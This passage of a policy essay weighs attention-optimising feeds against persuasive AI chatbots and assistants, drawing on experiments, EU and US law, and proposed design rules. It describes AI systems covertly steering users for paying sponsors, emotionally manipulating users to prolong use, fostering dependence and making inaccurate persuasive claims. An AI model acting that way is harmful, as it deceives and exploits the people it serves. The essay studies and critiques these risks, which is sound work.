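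There is less evidence about the more serious harms. Researchers can ask people how long they mean to spend on an app and compare the answer with how long they stay. To show that an app has damaged someone's ability to choose her goals, researchers would have to follow her for years and distinguish the damage from an ordinary change of mind. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and that few long-term studies exist.

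### Why persuasion might be worse

A company that can steer what people want can sell that ability. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge call the resulting market the *intention economy*, which they define as "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'" (quoted in Fast Company Middle East). Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025) relates their paper to Simon's work on scarce attention.

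According to the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, an assistant in such a market might learn from conversation what someone is likely to want before she has made up her mind. It would pass this information to a network where companies bid to influence her decision, and then steer the conversation accordingly. For example, it could recall that she has been feeling overworked and offer to book the film they had discussed. Chaudhary and Penn describe the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time", because it connects what people attend to now with what they choose later.

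They also think it affects people's agency more deeply. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Beware the Intention Economy*, borrows a phrase from Williams to say that language models can act on what users want and also on "what they want to want". Its examples range from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate.

Much of this trade might involve little persuasion. If the overworked woman was going to the cinema anyway, the assistant has only predicted her choice. A cinema that pays per booking would then have the same problem as Ad B's advertiser.

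The evidence that such a market is coming is also indirect. It includes OpenAI's 2023 request for data that expresses human intention and Apple's 2024 tools for predicting what a user will do next. But an assistant has to infer a user's intentions even to book the right train, so these projects don't show that either company plans to sell that information. Chaudhary and Penn themselves call the intention economy an "aspiration" of the industry, and Penn says the developments aren't necessarily bad.

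Kokotajlo raised the political version of this worry a few years earlier in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay he labelled speculation. He expected AI to become gradually better at changing minds, and defences to improve too. He predicted a decline, though not a massive one, in society's ability to work out what is true. He thought even a modest decline would be dangerous because it would make every other problem harder to notice and solve. His persuasion tools included feeds and search engines as well as chatbots. An owner who used a feed to spread an ideology would no longer be optimising only for attention, even if the feed looked the same to its users.

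Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, starts from evidence that persuasion is difficult. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard to manipulate in a short encounter with someone they have no reason to trust. But friends and partners probably influence people's views much more, and Barnes concludes that the main limit on persuasion is the supply of personal time. AI could remove that limit in two ways:

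- **A companion** forms an emotional bond with its user over some months. It then influences her opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that someone else controls the opinions.
- **An assistant** proves reliable on everyday matters that its user can check. She comes to trust it on matters she can't check, and lets it filter her news.

Barnes gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave a 15% chance to a stronger system, one that half of people would trust above all other sources after talking with it, even though they knew it might be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers".

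A companion or assistant wouldn't have to persuade anyone permanently. As Barnes points out, it is enough that the user trusts it and comes back before the effect wears off. Suppose each conversation moves her by ten points and 40% of any effect remains after a month, roughly as in the earlier British experiments. If she returns every month, the effect just after a conversation rises towards

$$\frac{10}{1-0.4}\approx 16.7 \text{ points},$$

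and falls to about 6.7 points before the next one. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which the experiments didn't test. Still, the fading that makes a single conversation look harmless gives much less reassurance about a product that people use every week.

In Barnes's worst case, ideologies that spread aggressively would keep nearly all their followers, and society would split into isolated camps or settle into lasting authoritarian rule. But she considered the threat significantly smaller, perhaps by a factor of ten, than the threat from AI systems whose own aims conflict with people's.

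There are good reasons to expect smaller effects. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI may add little to what advertisers and campaigners have already learned, or that messages from opposing sides may cancel out. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work and simulations in which the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion limit the damage. A commenter on Barnes's essay pointed to research that tracked 2.2 billion online ads through to purchases and sign-ups and found only small effects. Another commenter replied that direct marketers have long run tests that show clear effects on revenue. But a test of two sales letters shows only which one sells more, unless it includes a holdout group that receives neither.

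Rival persuaders can cancel out each other's influence only if they reach the same people with similar success. That may not happen if one company controls the assistant that someone uses for everything.

### Why attention might be worse, or come first

Williams thinks freeing human attention may be the defining moral and political struggle of our time, because success in the others depends on it. For example, people can't resist propaganda if they are too distracted to read the rebuttal.

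This is a good argument for taking attention seriously, but losing a prerequisite isn't necessarily the greater danger. People also need sleep to resist propaganda, yet few would conclude that poor sleep threatens democracy more than propaganda does. To rank optimising for attention as the greater risk, we would need evidence that feeds leave people markedly less able to think about other matters.

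Attention might also come first because persuasion depends on exposure. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to find an AI's content persuasive if they interact with it for longer and in more personal ways. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, companions are free, their makers work to keep users attached, and marketers pay to have the companions promote products. If a law or a change in taste made people spend less time with companions, the marketers would have fewer chances to persuade them.

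But some persuasion needs very little exposure, as the British experiments with single conversations showed. A system can also reach many people without optimising for attention. People may open an assistant every day because it is good at spreadsheets, and an operator could use those visits to influence them without making any visit longer.

Optimising for engagement can harm users directly, even when nobody is trying to persuade them of anything. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous actions. Users who become dependent may lose agency.

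It is hard to say how common this is. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, which would be about a million people out of 700 million. But the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment, and OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, so the figure is poor evidence about attention optimisation. Studies of companions have also had mixed results. Some link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Loneliness may also lead people to use companions more.

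For beliefs, the case that attention is worse rests almost entirely on reach, because the measured effects on each user are mostly small.

### Whether the evidence can support a ranking

Shah would distrust much of this reasoning. He thinks that for a technology used by billions of very different people, an armchair theory does only slightly better than "a monkey throwing darts", and that even mediocre data should override it. He is also reluctant to defer to people who study recommender systems. As far as he can tell, they took up the subject because of bad arguments, so their continued worry is weak evidence. The same could be true of people who study persuasive AI.

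He applied this scepticism to persuasion tools too, and listed some assumptions behind the fear of them:

1. People are deliberately building technology to persuade others.
2. They will quickly see that AI is useful for this.
3. They will build it, and public outrage won't get it banned.
4. It will be very good at persuasion.
5. AI that fights propaganda will not exist or will not work.

Assumptions that are each plausible can be fairly unlikely to all be true. If each of these five assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33% (0.8⁵). They aren't actually independent, since people are more likely to build a tool that works.

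Shah made this list several years ago, and some of the assumptions now look safer. Companies train sales agents on commercial conversations, and some political campaigns reportedly use AI to chat with the public. The experiments support the fourth assumption much more strongly for immediate changes of opinion than for lasting ones. However, Bengio and colleagues include a study in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later. The study also shows that persuasion can improve people's beliefs.

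The last assumption remains open. Shah guessed that AI would help fact-checkers more than propagandists, because people enjoy starting controversies more than checking facts, and software has no such preference. His opponent in the debate expected each political camp to build fact-checkers that overlook its own propaganda. Nobody has tested either prediction at scale.

Although the evidence for ranking the two risks is weak, one could still be greater than the other, and both could be large. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed. Shah advised finding out whether the assumptions hold before raising the alarm. That is sensible when a question takes months to answer, but a study of how assistants affect the way children form their goals might take fifteen years, and the children would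 have grown up with assistants by the time it finished.

Shah's scepticism is now more convincing about agency than about beliefs. Randomised experiments have measured changes in belief from both feeds and chatbots, though their results differ in the details. For the harms that Williams considers most serious, there is hardly any data that could outweigh a theory.

### One million people

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on reach and direction. Take a population of $N$ people. A system reaches a share $r$ of them and changes the minds of a share $c$ of its users on some question with two sides. Of those who change, a share $q$ move towards the more favoured side and the rest move the other way. The number of changed minds and the net shift are then

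$$\text{changed}=N\,r\,c,\qquad \text{net shift}=N\,r\,c\,(2q-1).$$

A feed reaches 80% of a million people and changes the minds of 5 in every 100 it reaches, in mixed directions. A persuasive chatbot reaches 2% and changes the minds of 10 in every 100, all in the same direction. In the last row, the operator builds the same persuasion into an assistant that half the population uses.

| System | Users | Minds changed | Share moving the favoured way | Net shift |
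|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, nearly balanced | 800,000 | 40,000 | 52% | 1,600 |
| Feed, tilted | 800,000 | 40,000 | 60% | 8,000 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 20,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Persuasive assistant | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100% | 50,000 |

The feed changes twenty times as many minds as the chatbot, although the chatbot is twice as effective with each user. The chatbot causes a slightly larger net shift because the feed's changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. If more than 52.5% of the feed's changes went the same way, its net shift would be larger than the chatbot's, and a survey could easily miss that difference. The assistant ranks first on both measures, although it is no more persuasive per user than the chatbot.

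The right measure depends on the harm. If the concern is false beliefs, each of the feed's 40,000 changed minds may matter, whichever way it moved. In an election, the net shift matters more. If everyone votes and every changed mind switches sides, the chatbot moves the margin between two candidates by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, while the assistant moves it by ten points.

Competition between assistants would reduce the net shift in opinion without reducing the number of people affected. Suppose one company's assistant reaches 30% of the population and argues for one side, while a rival's reaches 20% and argues for the other. Together they still change 50,000 minds, 30,000 in one direction and 20,000 in the other, so the net shift falls to 10,000.

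Harm to agency has to be counted separately from harm to beliefs. If one in ten of the feed's users stays an hour longer each day than they meant to, those users lose 80,000 hours a day, though they may not have changed their minds about anything. The chatbot can harm at most its 20,000 users. A covert assistant is harder to assess, because the 450,000 users it fails to persuade are also relying on an adviser that secretly works for someone else. Whether that alone harms their agency is a philosophical question, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account applies most clearly to the people whose decisions the assistant changes.

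Most of the inputs are unknown:

- **Share of minds changed.** Experiments usually report an average movement on a scale. A ten-point average could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so "10 in 100" is not a measured result.
- **Tilt of the feed.** Researchers have measured it for a few platforms and periods, and a platform can change it by changing its algorithm.
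- **Exposure within the assistant.** Having 500,000 users doesn't mean having 500,000 political conversations. If only a tenth of them ever discuss the question, the assistant changes 5,000 minds, far fewer than the feed does.
- **Duration.** In the longest follow-up of the British experiments, about 15% of the AI's effect remained. If the same share of changed minds lasted, the chatbot's 2,000 would fall to 300 and the assistant's 50,000 to 7,500, unless people kept using them. Nobody has comparable figures for feeds.

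An assistant might be able to shift people's opinions without having political conversations with them. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with an AI that made biased suggestions. After about five minutes, their opinions had moved 13 percentage points towards the AI's side, and fewer than 30% had noticed the bias. A company could influence people this way while they write emails.

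On these numbers, feeds are probably the greater risk to agency today, because so many people use them for so long. They may also change more beliefs than persuasive AI. But a persuasive assistant with wide reach would be the greater risk to beliefs, because it could move many people in a direction chosen by one company. Going from the chatbot's 2% to the assistant's 50% might not take years of growth, because an operator whose assistant already has the users could do it by changing the assistant's instructions, which made a large difference in the book experiment.

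## Matching rules and design changes to the kind of system

European law treats attention and persuasion differently, though it doesn't use those terms. Regulators examine whether the owner of a product that holds people's attention managed the risks of its design, while in cases of persuasion they examine the method used and the decision that followed. US law draws the line less clearly. In *Attention Capitalism*, Newman (2026) notes that US advertising law generally doesn't separate exploiting attention, which is roughly what the furniture shop does to sell sofas, from extracting it, which is what a feed does.

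The table gives the main rules in force.

| Rule | What a regulator or claimant must show | Must anyone's behaviour have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A very large platform assessed a risk badly or did too little about it | No |
| US negligence law | A company designed its product without reasonable care and this injured the claimant | Yes, and the result must be an injury |
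| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impaired an informed decision | Apparently yes, with significant harm either caused or reasonably likely |
| EU political advertising regulation | Someone broke the rules on labelling, sponsors or targeting | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A trader misled or unduly pressured consumers | No, a likely change in the average consumer's decision is enough |

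### Attention cases in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires most platforms to explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to mental wellbeing, minors and elections. A company breaches this last duty by handling the risks poorly. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that the company wanted compulsive use, though a system's reward, such as viewing time, is useful evidence.

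In 2026 the Commission applied these duties to attention optimisation in three sets of preliminary findings, which the companies can contest. In a final decision, it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

In February 2026, the European Commission objected in preliminary findings to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

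In July the Commission turned to Meta. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* reports that it wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default on Facebook and Instagram, and recommendations less focused on engagement. Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* notes that Meta pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents cap daily use at 15 minutes. The Commission answered that teenagers can easily dismiss the time-management tools and that the parental controls take time and skill to use.

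The November case against TikTok is the most relevant because it concerns the reward itself. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports the Commission's finding that the feed gives viewing time priority over users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggested, among other remedies, that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules, on the theory that videos that are harmless individually can do harm when users see hundreds of similar ones. They analysed about 20,000 videos along with internal documents, and said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

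TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps some of its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

Two proposals would go further, although neither was law in early December 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that they are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions:

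- **The KIDS Act**, proposed on 17 September, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. It would also ban infinite scroll without stopping points for minors and make providers prove that their services are safe, according to Mondaq's *EU KIDS Act Would Restrict Social Media Platforms' Access To Children*.
- **The Digital Fairness Act**, proposed on 11 November, would let adults switch off autoplay, streaks, unprompted notifications and simulated relationships, as A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

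### Attention cases in the United States

American states have also tried to legislate on social media algorithms. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 75 such bills across 35 states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

Families, school districts and state attorneys general have also sued the companies. A family suing for negligence has a harder task than the Commission, because it must show that the design injured a particular child. The companies can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's posts.

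In November 2023, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California overseeing many of these cases, ruled that design claims about weak parental controls and hard-to-delete accounts could proceed. She blocked similar claims about endless feeds and engagement-seeking algorithms, the features closest to the attention reward. A California state judge had allowed a broader negligence claim a month earlier, so the outcome may depend on the court.

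We can learn little about causation from settlements. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but Martin reports that Commission officials think the agreement doesn't go as deep into the recommender as their own case. TikTok and its parent company also agreed to pay $400 million in another US case, but that case concerned children's privacy, according to Qazinform.

### Persuasion and the decisions it distorts

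The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It kept the wording "objective" or "effect" from the earlier draft, but it is narrow because it also requires all three of a manipulative technique, an impaired decision and significant harm. It probably wouldn't cover the persuasive chatbots in the book experiment, because ending up with the wrong e-book would hardly count as significant harm.

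The word "purposefully" may narrow the ban further. If training for longer conversations teaches a chatbot to make users feel guilty, it is debatable whether anyone used the technique on purpose.

The political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, instead requires paid political messages to carry a label and name their sponsor. Targeting them online with personal data generally requires the person's explicit consent. These rules apply whether or not the message persuades anyone. They also don't require the message to be true, so a properly labelled chatbot could comply even if 30% of its claims were wrong.

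Consumer law is broader in that it doesn't require significant harm, though it covers only commercial practices. The Commission's 2021 guidance, which doesn't bind courts, counts continuing to scroll through a feed as a "transactional decision". On that reading, a law about persuading consumers also covers misleading ways of keeping their attention.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says the act would keep the definitions of misleading and aggressive practices and explicitly ban *dark patterns*. These are interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already prohibits deceptive interfaces on platforms. The first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was partly for blue ticks that misled users about which accounts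 X had verified.

### A companion chatbot that carries advertising

Suppose a companion app has two million adult users in the EU. Its engineers reward long conversations, and manufacturers pay it a commission on purchases. One user, Ana, talks to her companion every evening.

| What the companion does | Law in force | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at a secret when Ana says goodbye | Perhaps consumer law, if staying counts as a transactional decision | Ana could switch off the simulated relationship |
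| Recommends a €60 face cream without disclosing the commission | Consumer law, because it hides a commercial purpose | Disclosure and confirmation, if the companion also places the order |
| Labels the advertisement but describes rival creams in flat, accurate words | Probably nothing | Probably nothing, unless a regulator calls it a dark pattern |
| Raises a referendum because a campaign paid for it | Political advertising rules, so it must label the message and name the sponsor | Little |
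| Leaves Ana dependent on it after a year | Perhaps the AI Act, if someone can prove a prohibited technique and significant harm | More control for Ana, and stronger duties if she were under 18 |

The DSA, the main European law on attention, is largely missing from the table because it doesn't cover the attention layer of this product. It defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and disseminates it to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. An app on which users publish characters for others might qualify, but two million users is far below the threshold for the systemic-risk duties.

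The farewell is the hardest behaviour to classify. The existing directive bans traders from telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. A companion that claims it will suffer if Ana cancels her subscription does something similar. But the experiments found that hinting that users would miss something kept them longer and annoyed them less.

The proposed rules on AI agents would not cover the face cream case. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. But these rules apply to software that concludes contracts for people. If a companion talks Ana into buying the cream herself, only the general rules on hidden advertising would apply.

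If Ana were 15, the KIDS Act would require the provider to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. He also notes that the AI Act was not written with chatbot relationships in mind. The KIDS Act probably wouldn't cover the furniture shop's sales chatbot, because, according to The National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act*, systems limited to specialised functions such as certain customer-service tasks wouldn't count as general conversational chatbots.

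In the United States, Ana's family could sue if the companion injured her. Section 230 may protect the company less here, since its own software wrote the messages. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI proceed, and said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Long-term holdouts for feeds

Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exclude some users from design changes continuously for at least 12 months, with public results and an independent audit. Most experiments on feeds ended after weeks or a few months, and this would address that weakness.

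A platform with 100 million users could hold out 1% of them. If 1% of those answered a survey, it would have 10,000 answers, and it could collect as many from other users. It would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of

$$2.8\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{10{,}000}}\approx0.04$$

standard deviations. That is about the size of the effect of the best alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The platform would have to pay for the surveys, since its engagement records contain no measure of belief.

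A holdout compares this year's feed with last year's, so if both rank by viewing time, it can't show the effects of ranking by viewing time. It also misses changes in what people post, because both groups read the same authors.

Holdouts can also harm the users in them. TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users, according to an internal review that Martin describes. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. We can't know whether the changes would have helped him. But a duty to run holdouts should exempt safety features, or at least exclude minors and end the test at the first sign of harm. A full-year holdout is much easier to justify when a change is meant to increase engagement, because the held-out users then avoid the risk.

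### Ranking by what users say they want

Stated preferences help only if the ranking gives them enough weight. For example, a feed might give each video 0.01 points per second of predicted viewing and subtract 0.1 points if the viewer has tapped "not interested" on similar videos. If a viewer has done this for dieting videos, but is predicted to watch a new one for 50 seconds and a cookery video for 20, the dieting video still wins by 0.40 to 0.20. The penalty would have to exceed 0.30 points to change the order.

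The KIDS Act's ban on relying *solely* on engagement has the same weakness, because a platform could comply by adding stated preferences with a tiny weight. A regulator should test whether unwanted videos disappear and stay away, as the Commission apparently did when it found that TikTok's button stops working after a while.

The best evidence that ranking by stated preference has an effect comes from the 2023 audit of Twitter, where it produced a selection of posts that was less angry but more one-sided. Nobody has shown that it would improve lasting beliefs. It is also unclear how much it would reduce engagement, since chronological feeds reduced engagement substantially and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hardly changed it.

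Moehring and colleagues warn that chronological feeds reward spam-like posting. They prefer ranking by clearer signals of what people want, such as long comments, survey answers and purchases. Purchases are a risky choice, though, because a feed that ranks by them has a conversion reward. A platform that switched from viewing time to sales would have replaced attention optimisation with persuasion optimisation. Newman's proposed tax on selling attention could push companies the same way if it fell on payments per impression but not on commissions.

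### Labels, separation and accuracy for persuasive systems

Labels are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is weak. In the book experiment, removing the instruction to persuade lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points, about six times as much as adding a warning and labels did.

This is a good reason to separate advertisements from answers, provided the separation covers instructions, training rewards and launch metrics as well as screen layout. OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT would need to be checked on all these points. A shop that separated the two would probably lose little beyond what sponsors pay to be favoured in answers.

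Requiring confirmation before a purchase may not add much, because most people who kept their book still wanted it after learning the experiment's purpose.

An accuracy requirement suits the political chatbots better. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, so an auditor who checked 200 of them at random would expect to find between about 24% and 36% wrong, which is easily enough to flag the system. The book chatbots would pass such an audit because they rarely said anything false. Developers could also penalise fabrication in training, as in the simulated courtroom, though this would make the chatbots somewhat less persuasive.

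Slowing the conversation down is another option. AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Such limits would be maddening on every assistant, but they could be reasonable for paid political persuasion. Similarly, EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, which gives them the time to think that Simon's father wanted, but voters can't withdraw a vote once they have cast it.

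### Limits on rewarding changes in the user

Companies can earn more from both feeds and persuasive chatbots by changing the people who use them. Researchers have tested penalties for this, mostly in simulations. A regulator could start with a simpler proposal from Moehring and colleagues, that platforms publish the metrics they use to judge product teams. This would reveal whether a company keeps whichever version of a product changes its users most profitably.

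Optimising for long-term value to users is risky if a company measures that value by whether people still use the app after a year. This measure rewards attachment, and a 12-month holdout would help the company find the version that creates the most attachment. Using long-term results to audit users' wellbeing, regret and beliefs is safer than using them as an engagement target.

A good rule would allow a system to be rewarded for changing a user's beliefs or habits when the user has chosen the direction of the change, and prohibit it when a sponsor has chosen the direction without the user's knowledge. An outright ban on such rewards would go too far, because it would cover guitar courses and apps for giving up smoking, which people use in order to change.

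### Ordinary argument

Rules against manipulation could also cover legitimate persuasion. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes dark patterns as practices that "push or mislead" consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. Taken literally, "push" could include every advertisement that changes what people buy, and a political version of the rule could include every persuasive speech.

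The laws in force avoid this by requiring more than a changed decision. The AI Act bans manipulation only where there is both an impaired ability to decide and significant harm, and under its recitals lawful advertising practices aren't in themselves harmful manipulation. These conditions protect ordinary argument, but they also allow a chatbot to steer people by making the alternatives sound dull.

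Rules based on the size of the effect would rate the chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories as worse than most propaganda. Rules about method are safer for free speech, because whether a claim is false or a sponsor is hidden is usually a matter of fact, whereas any government could accuse its critics of "undue emphasis". For persuasion that is accurate but selective, the most workable duty is probably to disclose who is paying and to offer a neutral comparison before the sales pitch. In tests on language models, asking for such a comparison nearly eliminated recommendations of the sponsored flight, and a regulator could require one without ruling on whose argument was fair.
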